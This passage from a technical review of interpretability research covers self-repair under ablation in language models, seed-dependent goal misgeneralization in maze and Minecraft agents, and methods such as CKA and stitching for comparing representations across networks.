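In the example, −0.3 = −1 + 0.7, so the formula counts 0.7 as self-repair although no backup exists. They attributed part of the effect to normalisation, the step that rescales activations between layers, and part to neurons that stop opposing a signal once it is gone. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. Self-repair can also change with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes a head whose self-repair grew steadily during further training on the Mary-and-John task, until an abrupt shift.

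Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is a single explanation after all. In each of four language models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal values to those for the opposite verdict. For 68 of the 81 later components they tested, the contribution changed roughly linearly, and 52 of these pushed harder for the verdict as the neurons' signal weakened. A dormant backup switching on would have produced a bend instead. On this account, self-repair happens mostly because later components already oppose the neurons' signal in the intact network, and ablating the neurons reduces that opposition.

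That evidence comes from one task, and the researchers chose components whose output was visibly linked to words for truth and falsity. But it fits with *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which reports that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other in five of seven model families even without ablation. So some of what looks like a response to damage is probably normal operation.

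When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads from GPT-2 small, the model's preference for the right name fell by 0.57 more if they held the eight backup heads at their normal output than if they let them change. The change in the backups' output therefore makes up for some of the loss, whichever explanation of its origin is correct.

All of this work concerns language models, where each layer adds its output to a running total, so information can bypass an ablated component. In the maze network, nothing bypasses the layer halfway through, so if the mouse still reliably tracks the cheese after an ablation there, another part of that layer must carry the cheese's position. The size of any drop in the mouse's preference for cheese is harder to interpret, because later layers may still amplify or dampen the remaining position information.

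### Edits outside the normal range

Ablating a neuron by setting it to zero can strengthen its signal instead of erasing it. Suppose a neuron has the value 10 on true statements and 12 on false ones. The midpoint, 11, carries no information about the verdict. A true statement normally puts the neuron 1 unit below the midpoint, but setting it to zero puts it 11 units below, which produces a signal for "true" eleven times as strong as normal.

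Ahmad and colleagues use such a scale to compare the common kinds of ablation, with the distance from the midpoint as the dose. Zeroing a neuron, setting it to its average and resampling it all give different doses, and the dose varies between inputs in ways the experimenter doesn't choose. Their linear rule holds only within the neurons' normal range, and the response flattens when they push the neurons well past it. Interactions also depend on the size of the change. For six heads in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far they moved the head's activation.

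Large edits can also make a component look sufficient when it isn't. In the network that averages A and B, moving A's mark to a false square at its normal strength gives both squares an equal signal of ½. If the experimenter instead sets A to 5.5 at the false square, the signal there is 2.75, far stronger than the signal at the real cheese. This shows that channel A can redirect the mouse, but not that A alone determines where the mouse normally goes. The edit to channel 55 of the maze network has the same limitation.

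Resampling keeps each component within its normal range because the values come from a real input. But the network may never produce the resulting combination of values, because the untouched channels can carry traces of a different square. The measured effect also varies with the choice of donor input. McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 replacement prompts because single replacements had very different effects.

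### What a report of redundancy should state

A report of redundancy should name the layer tested, since a network may hold one copy of a variable in one layer and many in another. It should list the components tested and say how the researchers chose them, ideally before they saw any ablation results. It should also say whether the researchers replaced activations with zeros, averages or resampled values, where the replacement values came from, and how those values compare with the activations' normal range.

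The threshold should specify which behaviour has to survive and how much of it. Xu found that ablating one group of heads in a language model increased the overall prediction error by only about two standard deviations more than ablating random groups did. The difference was more than fifty standard deviations when measured by the score of the correct word. A reader who saw only the overall error might conclude that the group hardly mattered.

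The control set should at least have the same number of components as the real set, and preferably a similar overall effect. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the real set in depth, damage and total change to the output. Removing these matched sets did not reveal the backups, so the result depends on which heads were removed, not just on how much the ablation disturbed the model.

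For the maze network, a complete finding might read: "We resampled channels in the layer halfway through the network, taking their values from mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The mouse still reached the cheese in at least 90% of test mazes when we resampled any five of these eleven channels, in fewer than 20% when we resampled all eleven, and in at least 90% when we resampled eleven other channels."

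## Do agents that differ only in their seed pursue the same goal?

If two networks differ only in their seed and head for different objects in the same maze, something inside them must differ too. Matching behaviour reveals little about what two networks have in common internally. Behavioural tests also need far less compute than searches over ablations, so researchers have run them on hundreds of agents.

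D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain why we should expect such divergence in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that perform equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data, much as a system with more unknowns than independent equations can have many solutions. Because the procedure selects models only by their performance, it cannot pick out the one that matches the designer's intention, and details such as the random seed determine which model it returns.

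D'Amour and colleagues test for underspecification by training a model several times, changing only details such as the random seed. They then run stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. If the copies do equally well on ordinary data but differ on the stress tests, the training procedure is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues found evidence of this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

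They distinguish underspecification from failures in which the training data reward the wrong feature. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Using the ink improved its score, so any well-trained copy should use it and fail in the same way on unmarked skin. With underspecification, the copies fail to different degrees.

However, agreement between seeds does not prove that the training data specified only one goal. In the maze task, the cheese was always in the corner, so the data did not distinguish reaching the cheese from reaching the corner, yet Langosco and colleagues saw the same misgeneralization in several seeds. Inductive biases can favour one solution so strongly that training produces it with every seed.

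### A thousand agents in a small maze

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) is the largest study of how seeds affect an agent's target. It started from another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which the target was a yellow line instead of cheese. When the test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, the trained agents usually went to the gem, across several seeds. They seemed to have learned to pursue a colour rather than a shape.

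That result is weaker than it looked, because the game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the network receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the red line in about half and the gem in about 20%, so the agent often had no red line in its picture to choose.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler version. The maze always had 5 × 5 squares, the objects had pure colours, and there were no dead ends, so the mouse could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours.

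One study trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, for 10 million steps each, and changed only the seed between runs. The seed determined both the network's initial weights and the mazes it encountered in training, so the study can't show which of the two caused a difference between agents. It then tested every agent in the same 1,000 new mazes, each containing two objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

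An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. To measure this, the experimenters paired a yellow line with an invisible object, and the agent touched the invisible one first about 20% of the time. They therefore treated reaching an object first 80% of the time as a full preference for it, and 50% as no preference. They measured skill by counting the steps an agent took to reach either object. Trained agents needed about 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random.

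With a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents remained skilled and strongly preferred the gem. Several were just as skilled but had no preference. When the same agents saw a green line instead of the red one, most were still skilled, but now many preferred the line while others preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their skill.

The test with the red line alone would have suggested that nearly all seeds produce agents with the same goal, but the test with the green line showed an existing disagreement. Agreement between seeds therefore depends on the test, and two agents that make the same choice in one unfamiliar situation may choose differently in another.

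### A choice between colour channels

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how the picture is stored. The network receives it as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. These colour channels are part of the input, unlike the channels inside the network that earlier sections describe. Yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so a yellow line on a black background shows up equally in the red and green channels, and an agent can learn to find it through either.

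Suppose an agent learned to use the green channel. It can't see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in that channel, so the agent can tell them apart only by shape, and it may choose the line because it was trained on lines. An agent that learned to use the red channel may choose a red line over the gem but ignore a green line. Whether an agent seems to choose by colour or shape therefore depends on the channel it uses and the colour of the line in the test.

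Shape still plays a role in this account. If the agents responded only to brightness in one channel, those that detect both objects would go to whichever was easier to reach, with no strong preference for the line.

The original mazes have textured backgrounds whose colours are unevenly spread over the three channels, which could make one channel more useful than another. The experimenters tested this with 100 new agents trained on plain black backgrounds. The results for the red and green lines became much more alike, as expected if the textures had caused the difference. When these agents had to choose between the two lines, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. The agents that preferred red lost some skill, but those that preferred green did not. The colour of the walls or of the mouse may explain this difference.

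If the choice of channel explains the apparent preference for colour, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line. A linear regression across the 100 agents confirmed the relationship, with the first preference accounting for 56% of the variance in the second (R² = 0.56). Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer fit. Sampling error can explain little of the remaining 44%, because a percentage measured in 1,000 mazes has a standard error of at most 1.6 points and the agents differed by much more than that.

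Part of the rest must come from agents that learned something else. The network trained with seed 8894 preferred a green line to a red line, and a red line to a yellow gem. The gem is bright in both the red and green channels, so the agent's choice of channel can't explain why the gem came last. The experimenters suggest that the agent learned both shape and colour, and that shape influenced its choices more.

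Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel contains the target. They expected these agents to agree because there was no choice of channel. But when the test offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents pursued each. Both objects are fully bright in the red channel, so the seed must affect something besides the choice of channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they don't know what it is.

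The whole study comprised 1,012 agents in six groups.

| Target in training | Background | Agents | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Textured | 100 | Most preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem |
| Yellow line | Black | 100 | Roughly even split between a red and a green line |
| Yellow line | Grey | 100 | No difference between tests with red and green lines, but more loss of skill |
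| Red line | Grey | 100 | More loss of skill |
| Red line | Black | 100 | Roughly even split between a yellow line and a red gem |
| White line | Black | 512 | Several kinds of behaviour that occurred in only one agent |

### Behaviours that appeared in one seed

White is full red, green and blue, so a white line gives the agent three channels to choose from. The last group was the largest because the experimenters wanted to look for rare results. They tested each of the 512 agents with eleven pairs of objects, in 1,000 mazes per pair, and searched the results by sorting them and running programs that detect clusters and outliers.

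Only the agent with seed 439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. The agent with seed 2875 strongly preferred purple lines but did worse than random movement when both lines had a single pure colour. Agent 9510 lost much of its skill when a maze contained two white lines, even though it had learned to reach a white line. Agent 2505 had no colour preference and was skilled in every test.

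Some of the more than 11,000 measurements will also look odd by chance. One agent had a slight circular preference, for cyan over yellow, yellow over purple, and purple over cyan. All these percentages were between 45% and 50%, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider the circle almost certainly a statistical artefact. Chance in the test mazes can't explain a strong preference over 1,000 mazes. But with only a single case, the frequency of such agents is very uncertain, and the small maze may exaggerate it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concede that their environment might be too uniform for agents to learn anything that generalizes meaningfully.

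Rare seeds are a problem for experiments that train one agent per condition. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* uses one seed for each training history, in which an agent learns to reach one coloured shape or two in succession. It reports that shape usually influenced later choices more than colour did, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues seemed to find. The paper argues that testing many combinations of colours and shapes partly makes up for using only one seed per history. This is reasonable for averages over many agents, where the effects of rare seeds should partly cancel out, but less so for claims about any one history, because a second seed might have produced a different preference.

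The same paper contains some evidence that an agent's preferences don't depend only on its seed. A model that predicts these preferences from the agent's training history alone, without information about the seed, fits better than the alternatives it was compared with. But the paper never repeats a training history with another seed, so it can't show how much of the remaining error is due to the seed.

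### One Minecraft agent

A 5 × 5 maze is very small, and networks trained on richer tasks might have less freedom to diverge. The best evidence comes from VPT, an agent with 250 million weights that plays the video game Minecraft from the images on the screen. OpenAI trained it first to imitate people in 70,000 hours of video and then, by reinforcement learning, to make a diamond pickaxe. Making one requires a long series of steps that usually begins with chopping down a tree.

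Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, looked for situations in which VPT would pursue the wrong target. Because vision networks often recognize objects by incidental features, they placed villagers in brown clothes under the leaves of trees. VPT sometimes attacked the villagers but stopped when they ran away. The researchers then used invisible blocks to hold a villager in place beneath leaves and logs. In roughly 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches.

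Estimating a rate like this takes many episodes because VPT samples its actions from a probability distribution. When the experimenters placed it between two such villagers about 100 times, it went to the left one in about half the runs, went to the right one in about half, and ignored both in a few.

They also examined the attention heads of the network. VPT's heads move information between frames of video, and its memory covers the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. At each moment, a head distributes its attention over these frames in shares that add up to 1. Several heads had recognizable roles:

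- Head 0.8 (head 8 in layer 0) attends to the previous frame whenever the inventory menu is open.
- Head 0.9 also attends to the previous frame, except when the menu opens or closes, when it attends to the current one.
- Head 1.2 attends mostly to every fourth frame, and did so even when the experimenters showed the same picture 1,000 times.
- Head 2.2 attends to the current frame when the agent looks up, for example to chop the higher logs of a tree.

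A role of this kind describes where a head gets its information, but not how that information affects behaviour. To measure that effect, Jucys and colleagues recorded an episode in which VPT attacked a villager, then zeroed the heads' outputs one number at a time. The probability of an attack changed noticeably only in frames where it was already uncertain whether the network would attack. In layer 0, the most influential outputs belonged to head 0.9.

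All of these findings come from one trained network. The experimenters compare themselves to a "behavioral biology lab with a single rat" and ask whether any of the findings would hold for another saved copy of the same agent. They predict that VPT agents retrained with other seeds might behave differently towards the villager under the leaves.

### 140 versions of the same agent

Training VPT from scratch many times would take a great deal of compute. The 2026 release *MultiSTEVE-1s* instead provides 140 versions of VPT that were fine-tuned, or trained further, to follow instructions, along with more than 1,000 checkpoints.

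The method comes from Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), in *STEVE-1*, who spent only about $60 on computing. They took recorded Minecraft play and picked later moments in each recording as goals for the actions that came before. If a player ended up chopping a tree, for instance, the preceding actions became an example of how to reach that scene. A separate network turns the 16 frames around the chosen moment into a list of numbers z, the goal. One part of VPT turns each frame into a list of visual features x, and a later part uses these features to choose actions. Between the two parts, the method inserts the goal:

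x → x + Wz + b

Here W and b are new weights learned during fine-tuning, which also adjusts the network's existing weights to predict the recorded player's next action. Another network translates written instructions into goals, so a user can type what the agent should do. The original STEVE-1 could reliably do 12 of 13 short tasks, such as collecting dirt or wood.

The 140 versions share the same settings and differ only in the random elements of fine-tuning. In some runs, the initial weights and the data vary freely. In others, the only difference is the least significant bit of a single initial weight, which changes that weight by roughly one part in ten million in the common 32-bit format. Yet *MultiSTEVE-1s* reports that agents whose initial weights differ by one bit act nearly as differently from each other as agents trained with full randomness.

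Such a small change can grow because each training step starts from the result of the last one. A slightly different weight changes the predictions and therefore the next update, and these differences can build up over many updates. The agents learn from recorded play, so the divergence can't come from the feedback from actions to training data that amplifies differences in reinforcement learning. The runs with a flipped bit also use the same data, so the divergence must arise in the weights during training.

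The comparison may understate the importance of full randomness. All 140 versions start from the same trained VPT, and the STEVE-1 method adds only W and b as new weights, so even "full" randomness changes only a small part of the starting network. Networks that learned Minecraft from scratch with different seeds might diverge more, as Nagarajan and colleagues' Atari results for random initial weights suggest.

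The agents were similarly skilled at tasks like those in their training, but they treated villagers very differently. In one setting, one agent killed villagers less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50% of the time. A gap that large would be very unlikely without a real difference between agents. If 140 agents all had a true rate of 20% and played 100 episodes each, their observed rates would usually range from about 10% to 30% by chance.

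The earlier rate of 30% for VPT thus can't be taken as typical of agents derived from it. An experimenter with only one fine-tuned version could have concluded that the problem was nearly gone or much worse. Tests of ordinary skill would not have exposed the mistake, since the agents did similarly well on them. Equal skill on the training task therefore does not imply equal goals outside it. The colour agents support the same conclusion in a simpler setting, where networks that reached an object in about four steps differed in which object they went to.

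The agents had more in common inside their networks. Several attention heads kept the roles they had in VPT, but how strongly they attended to the same meaningful frame varied substantially between agents and between checkpoints. A head might still attend to the moment when a menu opened, but give it a large share of its attention in one agent and a small share in another. An experimenter who checked only which frame the head attended to would miss this difference.

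The 140 versions inherited their heads from one parent, so they are not evidence that independently trained networks develop the same heads. Researchers can compare head 2.2 in one version directly with head 2.2 in another because of this shared parent. It is also unclear whether the differences in attention have anything to do with the killing of villagers. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the strength of a head's attention and see whether the rate of killing changed.

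### Different goals or different perception?

Some of these differences may come from what the agents perceive rather than from their goals. An agent that uses only the red channel can't detect a green line on a black background. If it goes to the yellow gem, it does so because the gem is the only object it can find, so calling the choice a preference would be misleading. Similarly, Jucys and colleagues describe VPT as mistaking the villager for a tree trunk. VPT might still have the intended goal of collecting wood and be wrong only about which objects are wood.

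The objection holds for many of the colour agents, but not all. Two of the 512 agents trained on a white line, with seeds 1278 and 410, had a very strong preference for a blue line. When the maze contained only a red and a green line, agent 1278 lost its skill, as expected if it could detect only blue. Agent 410 remained skilled, so it must have been able to find at least one of those lines, and blindness can't explain why it preferred blue to that colour. Their choice of the blue line alone would not have distinguished the two agents.

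The agents trained on a red line are also evidence against a simple version of the objection, because the yellow line and the red gem were both bright in the red channel, the only one these agents needed. A subtler version remains possible. In other tests, these agents avoided green and blue lines more than chance would explain, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents may have perceived those lines as walls. Yellow contains green, so some agents may have taken the yellow line for part of a wall too.

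A more direct test would present each object alone. An agent that reaches a lone green line in four steps can find the line and treats it as a target, so if it then passes the same line to reach a gem, it prefers the gem. An agent that wanders for 96 steps probably doesn't register the line. The experimenters used this design for the yellow line, which they paired with an invisible black gem.

Consistent choices are not enough to settle the matter. *Understanding Goal Generalisation* gives each object a score and assumes that an agent chooses A over B with probability

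P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

These scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting. This regularity makes it unlikely that the agents were merely confused by unfamiliar objects. But an object could score highly because the agent values it or because it is easy to see, and either would produce the same regular choices.

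The case for a perceptual error is stronger in Minecraft. In one episode analysed by Jucys and colleagues, VPT punched the villager for some time and then looked up to chop the logs above, much as it would after removing the lowest part of a trunk. In a preliminary experiment, they let VPT attack only when it gave the attack a probability of at least 99%. VPT then stopped attacking the villager but still chopped a tree, so the network seems to have been less certain about the villager than about real wood. The threshold was not a usable fix because it also prevented VPT from digging down through grass.

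The rates of under 5% and nearly 50% could differ because some versions are better than others at telling villagers from trunks. Differences in persistence could also contribute. Killing a villager takes about 20 punches, so an agent that looks up after ten will rarely kill one, even if it also mistakes villagers for trunks.

Because these agents follow instructions, experimenters could keep the scene fixed and change the goal. If an agent attacks the villager when told to collect wood but leaves it alone when told to collect seeds, it has probably mistaken the villager for a tree. If it attacks under both instructions, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may be ignoring its instructions. Lifshitz and colleagues found that their agent often did this and reverted to VPT's earlier behavior, which includes chopping trees. To prevent this, they had to increase the goal's influence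 on the action probabilities.

The network's structure allows another test, because the goal enters only after the first part of the network has turned the frame into visual features. An experimenter could take one agent that often kills villagers and one that rarely does, and train a probe on each agent's features to distinguish villagers under leaves from real trunks. If the probe worked only for the agent that rarely kills villagers, the two agents would probably differ in perception. If it worked equally well for both, the cause would more likely lie in the later layers, which combine these features with the goal.

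## How can two networks be compared when their units do not line up?

Unlike the 140 Minecraft agents, two networks that start from different random weights do not share a numbering of their units. A researcher has to work out which units in one correspond to which units in the other before asking whether both networks store the cheese's position in the same way.

### Permutation symmetry

Suppose a layer computes h = σ(W₁x) from its input x, where W₁ holds the layer's weights and σ acts on each unit separately. The next layer computes W₂h. Reordering the rows of W₁ reorders the units, and reordering the columns of W₂ in the same way cancels the change, so the network still computes the same function.

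This property is called permutation symmetry, and in a convolutional layer it applies to whole channels. The 128 channels halfway through the maze network have 128! possible orders, a number with more than 200 digits, and every order gives the same policy. Training from random weights does not favour any of these orders, so channel 55 in one network need not correspond to channel 55 in another. The cells within a channel do line up across networks, because every channel keeps the picture's layout.

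*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) lists other changes to a network that don't affect its output. One is to duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. Two networks can therefore have exactly the same policy even though one has a single copy of the cheese's position and the other has several.

### From matched units to matched geometry

To measure similarity, an experimenter runs both networks on the same n observations. The matrix X has a row for each observation and a column for each unit of the first network, and Y is the equivalent matrix for the second. The experimenter centres both matrices by subtracting each column's average.

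The strictest measure, one-to-one matching, pairs each unit with a single unit of the other network and picks the pairing with the highest total correlation. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) credits this approach to Li and colleagues. It also reports that Wang and colleagues later searched for matching groups of units and found only very small ones in intermediate layers.

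Procrustes alignment is looser, because it may rotate or reflect the second network's activations as a whole before comparing them. It looks for the matrix Q that minimises

‖X − YQ‖, with QᵀQ = I

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. One unit may now correspond to a mixture of units, but the distances between observations have to match.

Linear regression allows any weighted sums, so it can amplify a faint signal until it matches a strong one. Its score is the share of X's variance that Y predicts:

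R² = 1 − min ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

where the minimum is over all matrices B.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) doesn't fit a map at all. It asks whether the two networks treat the same pairs of observations as alike. In its linear form,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

CKA reaches 1 only if a rotation and an overall rescaling turn one set of activations into the other. It therefore ignores the same differences as a Procrustes alignment that allows rescaling, and it is stricter than regression, although it is often grouped with the loose measures.

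Unit-by-unit correlation and CKA can differ when two networks have the same units in a different order. Suppose that, across four mazes, a = (1, 1, −1, −1) records whether the cheese is in the upper or lower half and b = (1, −1, 1, −1) records whether it is on the left or the right. If one network has the units (a, b) and the other has (b, a), the correlation between their first units is zero, as is the correlation between their second units. If X and Y are the networks' activation matrices, with one column per unit, YᵀX contains two 4s and two zeros, so its squared norm is 32. XᵀX and YᵀY each have a norm of √32, so the CKA is 32/(√32 × √32) = 1.

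The table compares the network (a, b) with five others. The Procrustes column gives the cosine similarity after adding silent units to the smaller network and applying the best rotation.

| Units of the second network | Best one-to-one correlation | Procrustes | Regression R² | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (a+b)/√2, (a−b)/√2 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a, a, a, b | 1 (two units left over) | 0.97 | 1 | 0.89 |
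| √3·a, b | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.89 |
| b | 1 (one unit left over) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The network with units (a, a, a, b) holds the same information as (a, b), but the CKA between them is 64/(√32 · √160), or about 0.89. The score is lower only because the redundancy is uneven. A network with units (a, a, b, b) would score 1.

CKA also can't show that redundancy is the cause. A network with one strong copy of a gets the same score as the network with three ordinary copies, and the CKA between the two networks is 1. The score against (a, b) falls to 0.77 for a network with eleven copies of a and one of b, not far above the 0.71 for a network that lacks a.

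The opposite error may be more serious for goals. Suppose b stands for the walls and has ten times the variance of a, which stands for the cheese. If a second network contains b but not a, the CKA is still 0.995. Two maze networks could get a nearly perfect score because both represent the walls, even if only one represents the cheese.

CKA's reputation comes from a different test, in which Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights. They checked whether each layer was most similar to the layer at the same depth in another network. This was true in 99.3% of cases with linear CKA and 45.4% with linear regression. Regression works poorly on wide layers because a layer with at least as many units as there are observations can usually predict anything perfectly. The maze network's middle layer has 32,768 activations, so regression would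 have this problem with any set of fewer than 32,768 mazes. Treating each cell as an observation with 128 values would avoid it.

Finding the right layer is also much easier than showing that two networks share a goal. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on two different image collections had similar early layers but different later ones. Maze networks with different goals could likewise be similar in the layers that decode the picture.

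### Equal outputs from different representations

Braun and colleagues worked out how much a network's internal activity can vary while its function stays fixed. In a two-layer linear network, which computes W₂W₁x, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ for any invertible matrix Q multiplies the hidden activations by Q but leaves the output unchanged. This let them arrange the hidden activations into the shape of an elephant. In a standard nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits, they arranged the activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image.

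One experiment moved the weights of linear networks at random among perfect solutions and compared the networks' activations. Regression scores depended mainly on the kind of solution and only slightly on whether two networks computed the same function. A high or low score is therefore poor evidence of whether two policies share a goal.

Robustness to noise in the weights removes this freedom, but good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not. The linear networks that tolerate weight noise best are those with the smallest value of ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² (where X here holds one input per column), and their hidden activations are all rotations of one another. Any two of them therefore have a CKA of 1, although their individual units may still not match.

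This analysis describes which solutions exist, not which ones training finds. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) tested which solutions training finds in linear autoencoders, simple networks that learn to reproduce their input. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of independent runs at each finite sample size reached a CKA of 0.99. With weight decay, which penalizes large weights, pairs reliably reached that level when trained on 4,096 or more samples.

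Image classifiers followed this theory only in part. Shi and colleagues had predicted that runs without weight decay would not reliably agree on which images are most alike, but at 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs agreed. So the training recipe affects how similar two seeds become, but predicting the similarity of two PPO-trained maze networks from the recipe alone would be risky.

### Stitching and other functional tests

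Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. The experimenter connects the early layers of network A to the later layers of network B and measures how well the combined network performs. If it performs well, A's activations contain the information B's later layers need, in a format they can use.

*R3L* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) applied this to reinforcement learning by replacing each activation vector with a list of its cosine similarities to the activations for a fixed set of reference observations, called anchors. Reordering or rotating the units doesn't change these similarities, so agents trained to act on them can exchange parts. However, the agents have to train in this format from the start. The anchors' activations also shift as the early layers learn, which *R3L* counters with a running average. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026)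 describes the same drift. A probe fitted to one checkpoint may therefore fail even on a later checkpoint of the same run.

A second method works on ordinary agents after training. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, collected pairs of matching observations and fitted a map

x → Rx + c

from one agent's activations to the other's. They split each network where its convolutional layers end and tested the combinations in CarRacing, a game in which a car follows a track seen from above. When both agents had trained on the same task with the same grass colour, they differed only in their seeds.

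| Grass colour for both agents | Score when joined directly | Score after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 175 ± 304 | 822 ± 62 |
| Red | 43 ± 205 | 807 ± 52 |
| Blue | 11 ± 122 | 814 ± 52 |

Agents from different seeds therefore used incompatible formats, but a linear map largely removed the incompatibility. The experimenters fitted the map only to matching activations, not to the reward, so it can't have learned to drive. The result held only partly in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, where stitched agents did much worse than intact ones. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that small mismatches build up until the craft crashes.

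This is the most direct evidence that reinforcement-learning agents from different seeds can encode a task in interchangeable ways. It does not isolate the goal representation, because a driving agent also needs to encode the car's position and the bends of the track.

In the maze, stitching could help show which layers encode the goal. An experimenter could join the early layers of a cheese-seeking network to the later layers of a corner-seeking one, then test the mouse where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. If the mouse went to the corner even though the aligned activations still encoded the cheese's location, the preference would probably lie in the later layers.

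A probe trained to decode the cheese's square from network A's activations can also be tested on B's activations, once the map has converted them to A's format. Without the map, even a good probe may fail. In the random walks of Braun and colleagues, a decoder fitted to the first set of activations quickly became inaccurate while the network's output stayed the same. Training a new probe on B is a weaker test, because it can succeed even if the two formats have nothing in common.

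A steering vector can also test causal use. The cheese vector v is a difference between two sets of activations, so the constant c cancels and v translates to Rv. If subtracting Rv makes the second mouse ignore the cheese, the two networks probably encode the cheese in the same way up to a linear map. If subtracting Rv does not have this effect but subtracting the second network's own cheese vector does, the second network uses the information but the map has not captured how the network encodes it.

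An experimenter can also avoid alignment by labelling each channel with the variable it best predicts. Researchers have automated this labelling for a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The experimenter can then count the cheese channels in each network, which CKA does not allow, but must still check the count with ablation and sufficiency tests.

### Both networks must see the same observations

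All these measures except labelling need matched rows, meaning that row 10 of X and row 10 of Y must come from the same observation. Recordings of two agents playing on their own don't satisfy this. A cheese-seeking mouse gets many observations of itself beside the cheese, while a corner-seeking mouse gets observations of itself in the corner, so any difference in activity may come from the observations rather than the networks.

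Ricciardi and colleagues obtained matching images from two versions of a game by replaying the same sequence of actions in both, or by recolouring the images directly. Replaying required the game to be deterministic and both versions to start from the same environment seed. For two maze networks, showing both the same pictures of a fixed set of mazes, with the mouse placed on every free square in turn, would be enough. Using only frames that one agent visits would test the other on situations it rarely reaches itself.

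The mazes should also keep the cheese away from the corner. Otherwise, channels that track the cheese and channels that track the corner are active in the same place, and networks with different goals look alike. The experimenter could reduce the influence of the walls by comparing cheese vectors instead of raw activations, since subtracting the activations for the same maze without cheese removes most of the similarity unrelated to the cheese.

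### How high a score chance can produce

In the four-maze example, a CKA of 1 is weak evidence because a third of all shuffles of Y's rows also give 1, even though shuffling destroys the correspondence between the networks. The rest give 0.5, so the average is 2/3. For the network (a, a, a, b), the average is about 0.60, and a third of the shuffles reach the original 0.89.

Shi and colleagues give the exact average for random pairings of n observations:

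chance CKA = √(D_X · D_Y) / (n − 1)

Here D is the effective number of directions in which a network's activations vary. It equals (Σλ)² / Σλ², where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the separate directions. D is 2 for (a, b) and 1.6 for (a, a, a, b). Two layers that vary equally in 100 directions would have a chance CKA of about 0.50 on 200 mazes and 0.01 on 10,000.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn such shuffles into a correction that works for any similarity measure. They shuffle the observations of one network, typically 200 times, and take as a threshold τ the score that chance exceeds at most 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

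(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. An observed CKA of 0.8 with a threshold of 0.6 becomes 0.5. The shuffling assumes that observations are interchangeable. Frames from one maze resemble each other, so an experimenter who uses many frames per maze should take this grouping into account when shuffling.

Searching many layers raises the chance level further. Two 15-layer networks have 225 pairs of layers, and the best of 225 scores will look high even if the networks are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues therefore recompute the maximum for every shuffle. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models, where earlier work had reported that more capable models grow more alike. After this correction, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure of shared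 neighbours, which compares the ten inputs most similar to a given input in each model and counts how many are the same.

Shi and colleagues object that this correction can distort a trend. The threshold for a maximum depends on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that match best. In one family of three language models, calibrating the maximum changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they chose the layer in advance, either the middle or the last, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families they tested. Networks that differ only in their seed have the same layers, so comparing them layer by layer avoids much of this problem.

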